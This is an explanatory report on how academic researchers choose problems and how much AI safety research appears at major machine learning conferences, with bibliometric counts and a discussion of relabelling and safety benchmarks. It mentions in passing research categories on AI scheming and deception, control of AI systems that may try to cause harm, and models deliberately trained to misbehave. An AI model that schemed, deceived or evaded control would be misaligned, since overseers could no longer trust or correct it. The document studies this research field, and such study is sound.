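# What determines whether academic researchers take up a new safety problem

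## How do university researchers choose what to work on?

A safety problem is a research question about preventing harm from a technology, such as how to keep a reactor cool after a power failure or how to make an AI system do what its designers intend. Companies can assign staff to such a question, but universities mostly can't because academics pick their own problems. A dean or minister who wants more work on a topic has to make it more attractive to them. In *The Direction of Biomedical Science*, Myers (2016) describes science policy as policymakers changing the incentives attached to different kinds of research and scientists deciding how to respond. A new safety problem therefore gets academic attention only when enough researchers judge it worth their time. That judgement depends a good deal on their career stage, who pays them and how their colleagues give credit.

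### Careers, money and credit

In the sciences, a doctoral student usually joins a professor's group and works on something close to the professor's own research, often because the professor's grant pays the student's stipend. *Risky Business* (Musser, 2026) describes how, when Brandon Ogbunu was visiting graduate schools in 2003, one prospective adviser mapped out ten years of his life, from studying one virus family to studying a related one to applying for a grant for a laboratory. A postdoc, who has a doctorate and a contract of a few years, has more say but often works on somebody else's grant too, and needs to publish papers before the contract ends.

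Assistant professors on the tenure track lead their own groups and can in principle work on what they like. After about six years, a committee decides whether to give them tenure, a permanent post, based largely on their publications. Tenured professors have the most freedom, but they would also give up the most by changing subject, because they have built up a trained group, equipment and a reputation around one subject.

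Universities generally pay professors' salaries, but grants cover most of the cost of students, postdocs, equipment and computing. Governments supply much of the grant money. American public institutions spent nearly $49 billion on biomedical research and development in 2012, according to figures Myers cites. Panels of fellow scientists usually rank the applications. In one experiment Myers describes, scientists gave lower marks to more novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Applying also takes time. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies* (2018) cites a 2008 survey in which faculty at top American universities spent 19% of their available research time preparing proposals.

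Academics work for reputation as well as money. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and the runner-up gets almost none. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) lists forms of credit including a model or effect named after the researcher, a Nobel Prize, a seat in an academy, a sizable office and the attention of graduate students. Hiring committees and grant panels need quicker measures, so they look at how many papers a person has published, how often other papers cite them and where they appeared. Most sciences publish mainly in journals, but machine learning relies chiefly on a few annual conferences, above all NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, whose reviewers accept or reject complete papers. Choosing a topic that those reviewers find strange is therefore risky for a student who needs acceptances to get a job.

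Credit also depends on whether other researchers are interested in the problem. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, and hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964, when physicists had a reason to care, and he got the credit. Rubin and Schneider use the case to argue that prestige builds up as individual scientists come to associate a name with an idea, not through a collective decision by the community. That is discouraging for anyone considering being the first to work on a neglected problem.

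### The choice as an inequality

These considerations fit into a rough inequality. A researcher moves to a new topic when

$$(C_{new} + G_{new} + I_{new}) - (C_{old} + G_{old} + I_{old}) > S$$

Here C is the credit the researcher expects, G is the funding, and I is the interest of the work, including any conviction that it matters. S is the switching cost: the time, skill, reputation and output that the move uses up. Nobody actually computes this, and the terms have no common unit. The inequality is useful because it separates the levers, meaning the things that a funder, university or scientist can change in order to shift what others study:

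- Targeted grants, which pay only for work on a topic the funder has named, raise G for the new topic.
- Prizes, famous converts and demand from industry raise C for the new topic.
- Arguments about risk raise I, if they work at all.
- Shared tools, datasets and access to AI models lower S, because a newcomer has less to build.
- Tenure and evaluation rules also act mainly on S, because they determine how much a gap in publications hurts.

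Researchers who study careers can measure one part of S, which they call the pivot penalty. It is the drop in a paper's impact the further the paper is from its authors' earlier work.

Researchers can also redescribe their existing work in newly favoured terms and collect some of the extra credit and funding with almost none of the effort of switching topics. Any intervention that raises C or G will attract this relabelling as well as real moves, unless somebody checks the content of the work.

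### When a neglected problem attracts people

So far expected credit has been a fixed number. It really depends on how many other people are working on the topic, and philosophers of science have modelled how. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who must choose between two methods of finding the structure of an important molecule. A method's chance of success rises with the number of people who use it, and if it succeeds, each of them is equally likely to win the prize. Choosing a method is then like buying a lottery ticket. Its value is the chance that the lottery pays out, divided by the number of tickets. If n of N chemists use method 1, one of them gains by switching to method 2 when

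$$\frac{p_2(N-n+1)}{N-n+1} > \frac{p_1(n)}{n}$$

where p is the chance that a method succeeds with that many users. Kitcher found that selfish chemists can end up sensibly spread over both methods, whereas high-minded chemists who each adopt the more promising method all end up on the same one. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, went further and explained the priority rule itself as a device for allocating researchers among programmes. It suits science, on this account, because a second discovery of the same thing adds little.

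The same arithmetic applies when ten researchers can work on either an established problem or a neglected one, with a prize of 100 points for solving either. In one version of the neglected problem, the first few people make fast progress, and in the other, there is little progress until enough people have joined. All the figures are invented. Each cell gives the chance of success, followed by each person's expected share of the prize.

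| People on the neglected problem | Neglected, fast start | Neglected, critical mass | Established problem (everyone else) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 60%, 6.0 points |
| 1 | 10%, 10.0 points | 2%, 2.0 points | 59%, 6.6 points |
| 2 | 18%, 9.0 points | 6%, 3.0 points | 57%, 7.1 points |
| 3 | 24%, 8.0 points | 15%, 5.0 points | 54%, 7.7 points |
| 4 | 28%, 7.0 points | 32%, 8.0 points | 50%, 8.3 points |
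| 5 | 30%, 6.0 points | 40%, 8.0 points | 45%, 9.0 points |

When everyone works on the established problem, each person expects 6 points. In the fast-start version, the first person to leave gets 10 points, the second 9 and the third 8, and each gains by moving. A fourth would drop from 7.7 points to 7, so only three move. With a switching cost of 3 points, only the first person moves, because they gain 4 points before the cost and the second would gain only 2.4. With a switching cost of 5, nobody moves.

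In the critical-mass version, nobody moves even when switching carries no penalty, because the first to move would drop from 6 points to 2. Yet having four people on the new problem would raise the expected number of solved problems from 0.60 to 0.82. Kitcher noticed this difficulty and saw that it gets worse in large communities, where one person's move makes little difference. His remedy was for a laboratory head to switch problems and take the graduate students along. In the table, a professor who moves a group of four raises each member from 6 points to 8, but a group of three would lose points by moving.

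A temporary grant can have the same effect. Suppose a funder adds 5 points for each of the first four people to take up the critical-mass problem. The first now gets 7 points instead of 2, which is more than the 6 from staying put, and the other three follow. If the funder then withdraws, all four stay, because they get 8 points each and could get at most 7.7 by going back. If the funder withdraws after only two have moved, both go back, unless returning is too difficult. So in this example, the same amount of money per person has a lasting effect only if the grant continues until enough people have moved that they would stay without it.

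Kitcher's chemists are interchangeable, which real academics aren't. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, gave each scientist a different amount of "scientific capital", meaning ability plus resources, and charged everybody the same fixed cost to enter a race. A scientist's expected payoff is

$$(V - xd)\,\frac{h}{H} - F$$

where V is the prize, x the value of the ordinary work given up, d the difficulty of the problem, h the scientist's own capital, H the total capital of everybody in the race and F the entry cost. Their example has three linguists with capital of 10, 5 and 4, a prize of 20, a difficulty of 5, an x of 1 and an entry cost of 4. If the two stronger scholars enter, the early-career linguist would get 15 × 4/19 − 4, or about −0.8, and stays out. Lower the entry cost to 3 and she would gain about 0.2, so all three take part. A high entry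 cost therefore keeps out the junior people first, and they are often the ones with the least invested elsewhere.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these models. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, pointed out that they suit races for a single discovery, like the structure of DNA. In most research, a significant discovery doesn't close the topic, and one group's result gives the next group something to work on. New arrivals may then add to the available credit instead of dividing it, for instance by citing earlier researchers, and that makes critical mass matter more. When Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated weaker versions of Kitcher's and Strevens's assumptions in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, some of the outcomes reversed. Strevens later explored, in *Herding and the quest for credit*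 (2013), several ways the credit system can leave far too many researchers on one programme. The models are best read as showing that a problem can attract no researchers even when everyone agrees it is worth solving. They don't establish whether a particular safety problem is in that position.

### Does unfamiliar work pay?

Some data bear on the credit term. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans measured the rewards for conventional and innovative work in biomedical chemistry in a paper published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015. The figures here come from the 2013 preprint, *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*. The researchers used about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, the American database of medical literature, to build a network in which two chemicals are linked once they have appeared in the same article. A later article can repeat a known link, make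 a new link between known chemicals, or bring in a chemical that nobody had studied. The researchers divided the repeated and the new links by whether the two chemicals belonged to the same cluster of related substances, which makes five strategies in all.

From 1983 to 2008, 85.8% of the links in the literature were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, although the number of unexplored links for every known one rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 by 2008. Many of the unexplored links are surely worthless, but if researchers had been responding to the available opportunities, the shares would probably have shifted at least a little.

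Innovative papers were cited more. Papers that only repeated known links averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. But innovative projects fail more often, and a project that is never published gets no citations. For a scientist who cares only about average citations, a new-link project is worth choosing if its chance of publication is at least 76% of a conventional project's (8.38/11.00). For a new chemical the figure is 65%. If 80% of conventional projects are published, for example, about 61% of new-link projects would have to be. Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that innovative projects succeed that often, and concluded that the extra citations don't make up for the extra risk.

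That last step is the weakest, because failed projects leave no abstract and the conclusion therefore rests on a plausible judgement about failure rates rather than on actual figures. Linking two chemicals for the first time is also a much smaller step than moving into a new field, which presumably takes more effort.

Foster and colleagues found that articles by the winners of 137 prizes contained new chemicals and new links more often than the typical article did. They attribute this to some scientists gambling on extraordinary recognition. Not every researcher can take that risk. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, the university's own account of the work, gives the example of a young researcher who must publish often and so prefers incremental experiments that journals are likely to accept.

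### Why causes are hard to identify

When researchers move into a neglected topic, several possible causes have usually changed at once, so the most recent intervention may not be what attracted them. In 1993, quantum computing was a small theoretical field. By 1996, Peter Shor had published his famous algorithm, experimenters had built a first quantum logic gate, and the American government was organising workshops and calling for proposals. It is hard to tell whether the money attracted the researchers or the algorithm attracted both.

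Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied ten technology fields, including quantum computing. They recorded whether each of 29 factors was present each year, and judged when each field became able to attract money and people without relying on a few backers. Early prototypes, networks of researchers, funding that tolerated failure and often a key paper tended to appear in the twenty years before that point. Snodin says this isn't enough to establish causation. Some of the pattern is also true almost by definition, since a field that can attract money will have funding.

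Large programmes are especially hard to evaluate. Myers gives the example of the BRAIN Initiative, an American neuroscience effort that involved six federal agencies and more than twenty other organisations. It affected so many fields that nobody can say which ones were unaffected, or how the others would have developed without it.

A natural experiment gets around this because it changes the circumstances of one group of researchers and not another, for reasons unrelated to how promising their work is. In 2001, for moral and political reasons, President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. The rule did not apply to scientists abroad. Furman and colleagues, whose study Myers summarises, compared American with foreign publications on these cells before and after 2001.

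This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that American laboratories published 100 papers before the restriction and 130 after it, while foreign laboratories went from 100 to 200. American output grew by 70 fewer papers than foreign output, which puts it 35% below where it would have been had it kept pace. The American figures alone would not reveal this shortfall, because they show a rise of 30 papers. The real estimate was a shortfall of 30–40%, which American scientists later made up, largely by collaborating with colleagues abroad.

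The calculation assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the restriction. Researchers can check whether the trends matched beforehand, but not whether they would have continued to match. The calculation also assumes that the restriction didn't affect the comparison group. If foreign laboratories expanded because the Americans were holding back, the estimate is too large. The stem-cell figure also can't simply be reversed to predict what a new grant programme would achieve, because restricting money for people who already want to study something is different from offering money to people who don't.

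## How much academic attention has AI safety received, and is it new work or new labels?

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. Its best-known part, alignment, is about making AI systems pursue what people intend. About one in 300 papers at the three leading machine learning conferences dealt with AI safety in 2019, and about one in 12 did in 2026. How large the rise really is depends on what counts as safety, which researchers disagree about, and on how many authors have relabeled work they were doing anyway.

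### The conference count

The figures come from a classification of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026. Researchers had a language model read each paper's title and abstract and choose one class: AI safety, truthfulness, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. They reserved the safety class for risks from the most advanced models and from misalignment, where an AI system pursues something other than what people intended. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in that class.

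| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The conferences more than quadrupled in size over this period, but that explains very little of the increase. If safety's share of papers had stayed at its 2019 level, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026 instead of 999. Most of the growth is recent. The share rose slowly to 1.5% by 2023 and then nearly tripled in a single year.

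The 25-fold rise in the share since 2019 is uncertain because it starts from only nine papers. If the language model missed another nine that year, the rise is only about half as large. The increase from 1.5% to 8.3% since 2023 doesn't start from so few papers. It is harder to assess how many papers the model wrongly counted as safety research. In 2019 these can't have exceeded 0.3% of all papers, since the model flagged no more than that, but they may be more common in recent years, when many ordinary papers about language models also discuss alignment or harmful outputs.

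Four subjects make up 73% of the safety papers. Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, has 657 papers, and training methods for alignment have 457. Adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to make a model fail, has 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 286. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

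Some problems that safety researchers discuss a great deal hardly appear in the classification. Only 34 papers in eight years are mainly about scheming and deception by AI systems. Nine are about control, which means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to, and five are about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them. The classification leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears, so it may miss much of the work on control. Still, the subject has barely reached the venues that matter most for an academic career in machine learning.

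### Who wrote the papers

The same researchers looked for ties between the papers and the established safety field. They listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders, searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for those names, and had a language model check whether each match was an affiliation, a credit or a passing mention. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a tie, compared with 150 of the 954 in 2026 whose full text the researchers could retrieve.

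The established field's output grew thirtyfold, but its share of papers fell from 56% to 16%. Papers with no visible tie to the field account for 800 of the 945 extra papers. The search missed some ties, perhaps a tenth of the affiliations by the researchers' estimate, and lists of this kind are usually incomplete. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) measured the field by its organisations and full-time staff, and a commenter replied that dozens of organisations were missing. But the search would have to have missed ties in about 380 of the 2026 papers to bring the share back to its 2019 level, which seems unlikely.

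So most recent safety papers probably came from people whom the listed organisations neither employed nor funded for that work. These people are not all academics, because they include staff at unlisted companies. The list also includes an academic institute, Mila in Montreal, which led 46 papers, about as many as Google DeepMind with 42. Google DeepMind staff appear as authors on 107 papers in total, so companies also take part in many papers that others lead.

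The falling share is much weaker evidence about why the outsiders came. An unaffiliated professor may have read an Anthropic paper, used software that a safety group released, or recruited a student who had taken a safety course, and none of this would appear in the acknowledgements. A funder's share of the papers would shrink if it had built the subject up enough to attract other people, but also if it had achieved nothing and everybody had come because chatbots became important.

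### Other counts and other definitions

In a second count, *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, compared with a rise from 0.7% to 6.1% in the three-conference classification. This agreement is reassuring about the technique, but the two counts aren't fully independent. About 59% of the papers Silva classified come from the same three conferences, and both counts used a language model to classify abstracts, with similar descriptions of safety in its instructions.

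Silva calls the definition of safety the main design decision in such a study. This study classified work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and catastrophe as safety, and work on discrimination and loss of privacy as ethics. Of the 2,182 papers that met the safety definition, only eight mention race. Silva objects that the field has adopted a definition of safety that excludes racial harm. Whether or not this objection is right, the definition has a large effect on how many papers count as safety research.

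The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has produced the broadest count of AI safety research. ETO defines AI safety as research on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real use. This includes explainability, bias, fairness and the testing of deployed systems as well as alignment. Staff labelled a sample of articles, wrote keyword rules that were right at least 74% of the time, and used the rules to train a classifier, which they then ran on the English-language AI literature. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, some people in the safety field have criticised this broader use of the term and others have praised it.

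ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Annual output quadrupled over those years, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research because AI research as a whole also grew. In a later release covering 2019 to 2024, the United States had 11,829 articles, China 6,772, Germany 2,588, the United Kingdom 2,471 and India 2,327. American output rose by 66%, Chinese output by 365% and Indian output nearly sixteenfold. Carnegie Mellon University published the most articles, with 646, and only two of the top ten organisations are companies.

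ETO stresses that these are estimates, and the two releases are hard to reconcile. In the earlier one, 30% of about 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had American authors. The later release has fewer such articles, even though it covers a period that starts and ends a year later, during rapid growth. The underlying data or the classifier presumably changed between releases, so comparing them would be unwise.

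How much academic attention AI safety appears to have received depends on whether the definition is broad or narrow. From 2019 to 2024, American output under the broad definition rose by two thirds, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 to 370. Someone using the broad definition might conclude that universities have long worked on AI safety and have mostly kept pace with the growth of AI, but under the narrow definition they had almost ignored it until about 2023.

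*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 9,439 papers on generative AI written between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five leading AI companies and six prominent American universities. A language model classified 1,178 of the papers as being about safety and reliability, either before or after a product's release. Universities contributed to 795 of these and companies to 383.

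Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit for papers with authors from several institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, this reduces the totals to 438 for the universities and 255 for the companies. Safety made up 12% of the universities' generative AI papers and 16% of the companies'. The companies had much more influence per paper, though. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities, mostly for alignment and for testing models. Research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from the universities. All six universities are rich, American and strong in AI, so the 12% can't be generalized to academia as a whole.

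| Count | What counts as safety | Where and when | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference classification | Risks from advanced models and misalignment | Three conferences, 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| Silva | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | Ten conferences, 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability before or after release | Generative AI papers from eleven institutions, 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 12% |
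| ETO | AI working as intended with few side effects | English-language AI articles, 2018 to 2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |

The widest definition here goes with the smallest share because the last column depends as much on the pool of papers as on the definition. ETO's pool includes a vast amount of applied AI research that would never appear at NeurIPS.

Of the 55,794 conference papers, 4.2% are about safety, but that share depends on the definition. Excluding the 657 interpretability papers, on the view that interpretability is basic science, lowers it to 3.0%. Also excluding alignment training, on the view that it mostly makes better products, lowers it to 2.2%. Counting only research on AI systems that might work against the people in charge of them (scheming and deception, control, and model organisms) leaves 48 papers in eight years, or fewer than one in a thousand.

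### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

All these counts rely largely on papers' own descriptions of themselves, with little checking. One way to check those descriptions is to examine what safety benchmarks measure, since machine learning researchers usually demonstrate progress on a benchmark, a standard test that gives each model a score. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models score well on safety benchmarks merely by being more capable. If so, a researcher could present a better general model as a safer one, which the paper calls safetywashing.

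The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They combined these into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. This score accounted for 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean that the more capable of any two models always got the better safety score, and −100% would mean that it always got the worse one.

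| Goal of the benchmark | Name | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Testing methods of supervising AI | QuALITY | 89% |
| Equal treatment in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | HarmBench | −31% |
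| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

For comparison, the general-ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance tests correlate at 81.5%. By that standard, the first four benchmarks in the table are hard to tell apart from tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. The last benchmark in the table has a strong negative correlation with capability, so a developer can't improve the score just by building a stronger model.

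Ren and colleagues found some of the strongest overlap with capability in alignment with human preferences and in scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. Alignment training and scalable oversight together account for 621 conference papers, or 27% of the safety total. In adversarial robustness, scores on older tests with misleading text rose with capability, but scores on tests with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, did not. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability, the largest subject, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

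A high correlation doesn't show that all 621 papers are capability research. The correlation is measured across different models, so a benchmark that is useless for comparing models can still show a real safety gain when a paper applies a new training method to one fixed model. Ren and colleagues make this point about one of the measures they criticise, but they doubt that researchers will keep holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular.

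Ren and colleagues also describe three ways in which capability work ends up with a safety label. People assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher produces is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and scientists who need money phrase their grant applications in terms of safety. The last matters most for universities and is plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how often it happens. Its measurements show that relabelling would be easy and hard to detect in much of the field, but not that it was common.

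Later work shows that a single benchmark can look like a capability test or not, depending on which of its scores is reported. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and identifies which were unsafe. The headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 correlated at 0.76 with a widely used knowledge test, while the share of harmless records that the model correctly passed correlated at only 0.16.

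F1 has a further defect here. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them and is right with a fraction π of its warnings, which gives it a score of

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

On R-Judge, π is 0.527 and the score is 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell the two kinds of record apart to some degree.

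Wang and colleagues also found that correlations from a handful of models are unreliable. The correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 when they tested only nine models. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared with eighteen models. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, which is better, but their less extreme correlations still deserve some caution.

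### The dispute over "mechanistic"

Interpretability has no comparable benchmarks, but there is an open argument about its labels. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), by two academic interpretability researchers, traces how the term "mechanistic interpretability" spread. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced it in 2020 in work on image models. The usual method in that field was to highlight the pixels that most affected a model's answer, and many researchers had begun to distrust it. Olah wanted a name for the more ambitious goal of working out the algorithm that the network's components carry out, which was a new approach in computer vision.

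Olah's group and its followers began turning to language models in 2021. University researchers in language processing had been studying how such models work internally since at least 2016. They had run a popular workshop on the subject since 2018, and their main conference gave it its own track in 2020. The newcomers often came from outside the field, and many worried that AI might threaten human existence. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, and neither group knew much about the other's work. When the newcomers began submitting to conferences, the established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing known methods.

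Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability." The strictest covers only studies that identify causes inside the network, and a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. People also use the term for whatever the newer community produces, and lately for all interpretability research. The label can be applied inconsistently, as it was with activation patching, a technique in which researchers copy part of a model's internal state from one run into another and see whether the output changes. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, classed the technique as mechanistic but classed the paper it credited with the technique as non-mechanistic. Other researchers had applied the technique to neural networks two years before that paper.

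Researchers from the older community then began to adopt the label themselves. Saphra and Wiegreffe say they did so because students were excited about mechanistic interpretability, professors need students, and charities had given millions of dollars in grants for it. Both come from the older community, so they are well placed to describe this, and their account fits the definition of relabelling. But their evidence consists of examples and public remarks. They don't count how many researchers changed their vocabulary or check whether those researchers also changed their methods.

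One later reply, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), proposes to settle the matter with a technical definition. An explanation is mechanistic if it concerns the model itself, refers to real structures in it, traces causes and could turn out to be false. This definition would classify papers by their content, regardless of who wrote them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives a more positive account, in which the dispute led both communities to re-examine and combine their methods. It also reports that researchers now often class probing, which tests whether information can be read off a model's internal state, as a mechanistic method, although probing is much older than mechanistic interpretability. But it describes the word "mechanistic" as not broadly adopted in academia, which is hard to reconcile with Saphra and Wiegreffe's claim that the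 older community increasingly embraces it.

The dispute affects the conference count because the classification puts interpretability under safety but explainability in a separate class with reliability. A study of a language model's internals could reasonably go into either class, and the choice may well depend on whether its abstract contains the word "mechanistic".

### How much of the growth could be renaming?

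The three conferences accepted 114 safety papers out of 16,042 (0.7%) from 2019 to 2022, and 2,214 out of 39,752 (5.6%) from 2023 to 2026. The published totals don't show how many of these papers are old work under a new name, but they allow a rough check. If all 1,278 papers on interpretability, alignment training and scalable oversight were merely renamed, and all fell in the later period, 936 later papers would remain. Placing them all in the later period minimizes the remaining growth, yet those 936 papers are still 2.4% of accepted papers in that period, more than three times the full share for the earlier years. Renaming in the subjects where critics have documented a problem therefore can't account for the whole rise.

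The check is less reassuring for work on attacking models. If adversarial robustness and red-teaming are removed in the same way, only 352 later papers remain, or 0.9%, which is hardly above the earlier share. This exaggerates the problem because the earlier share still includes adversarial robustness, the largest safety subject in those years. Even so, how much safety's share has grown depends heavily on whether a paper about jailbreaking a chatbot counts as new work.

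Many cases are probably a mix of new work and new labels. Silva used definitions that put robustness research on narrow models under reliability and the securing of highly capable systems under safety. By those definitions, a researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2019 and chatbots in 2025 would have moved into AI safety by applying familiar skills to a different model. The chatbot results are new and may be useful, so it seems unfair to call this relabelling. But the switch took little effort, and an intervention that attracts such a researcher may have no effect on someone who would have to learn a new field.

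The clearest new work is in subjects that went from almost no conference papers to a few dozen, such as tests for dangerous capabilities (55 papers), monitoring (53), and scheming and deception (34). There was little earlier conference work on these subjects to relabel. Together they make up 6% of the safety papers.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Learning more would require tracking researchers instead of papers, because one paper can include both newcomers and established researchers. For example, a second-year doctoral student might write a safety paper with a professor who has published on robustness for ten years. The student is new to the field, while the professor may have changed topic or may have changed only the wording.

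Publication histories could show how much of the growth in safety's share comes from newcomers and how much from established researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) links authors across 102,329 conference papers, partly with the help of DBLP, a public bibliography of computer science. It does this to measure how little safety and ethics researchers collaborate, but similar records would show when each author first published and on what. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 authors worked on safety in 2023, and that by 2026 the same 1,000 people include 40 safety researchers and 1,000 newcomers include 120. Safety's share has risen from 2% to 8%, but only 20 of the 140 additional safety researchers are established authors who changed their topic or their label.

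Distinguishing new work from new labels requires comparing each author's safety papers with their earlier ones. The lists of accepted ICML papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, include authors, abstracts, subject areas and keywords. If a researcher's keywords change but the references, datasets and methods stay the same, the work has probably been renamed. If the references change too, the researcher has moved to new work. A quicker test would be to delete words such as "safety", "alignment" and "mechanistic" from the abstracts and run the classification again. Papers that are no longer classified as safety would then be worth reading in full, since their original classification depended on a few words.

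Doctoral students pose a further difficulty because they have no earlier research topic to compare with their current one. A student may have joined a safety group for its subject, or for other reasons and then taken whatever project the professor had funding for. Applications to doctoral programmes, which usually state an intended topic, would help distinguish these cases, as would grant applications, including rejected ones. Universities and funders hold these records but rarely release them.

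## What does a researcher lose by changing topic?

The best-measured loss from changing topic is the pivot penalty, which is mainly a drop in citations. The main evidence comes from *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), which compares 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, and 1.7 million American patents, with their authors' earlier work.

### Measuring the distance

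Hill and colleagues judge how far a scientist has moved by the journals the new paper cites. They count how often each journal appears in the references of the author's papers from the previous three years, then do the same for the new paper. Each set of counts is a vector. The pivot size, as Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, defined it in their working paper, is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

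$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{R_{new}\cdot R_{old}}{\lVert R_{new}\rVert\,\lVert R_{old}\rVert}$$

It is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them.

Suppose a roboticist's recent papers cite a robotics journal 30 times and a control theory journal 40 times. A new paper cites the robotics journal 6 times and a safety journal 8 times. Only the robotics journal appears in both lists, so the top of the fraction is 6 × 30 = 180. The new paper's vector has length 10 and the recent papers' vector has length 50, so the pivot size is 1 − 180/500 = 0.64. If the new paper had cited the robotics journal 8 times and the control theory journal 6 times, the pivot size would be 0.04.

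A move that scores 0.64 is quite ordinary, since the median in 2020, leaving out papers on COVID-19, was 0.60. For a paper with several authors, Hill and colleagues average the authors' scores.

The measure is fairly resistant to relabelling. A researcher who adds "safety" to an abstract but keeps citing the same journals scores close to zero.

### How large the penalty is

Hill and colleagues call a paper a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. They sorted the papers into twenty equal groups by pivot size, and the share of hits fell steadily from the group with the smallest pivots to the group with the largest.

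| Outcome | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that are hits | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Chance of a hit, compared with the same researcher's other papers | 2.1 points higher | 1.8 points lower |
| Average citations, compared with the field and year | About 30% above | About 55% below |
| Preprints that later become publications | Nearly all | About two thirds |
| Patents in the top 5% of citations | 8.0% | 3.8% |

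The gap between the two extremes is 5.2 percentage points across all papers and 3.9 points when comparing papers by the same researcher. So roughly a quarter of the raw gap comes from differences between researchers who make large pivots and those who make small ones.

The evidence on unfamiliar work in biomedical chemistry leaves out failed projects because they left no record. Hill and colleagues partly filled this gap by following 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018 and identifying those that never reached a journal. Their data still leave out projects that scientists abandoned before writing anything, as well as the time spent learning a new topic.

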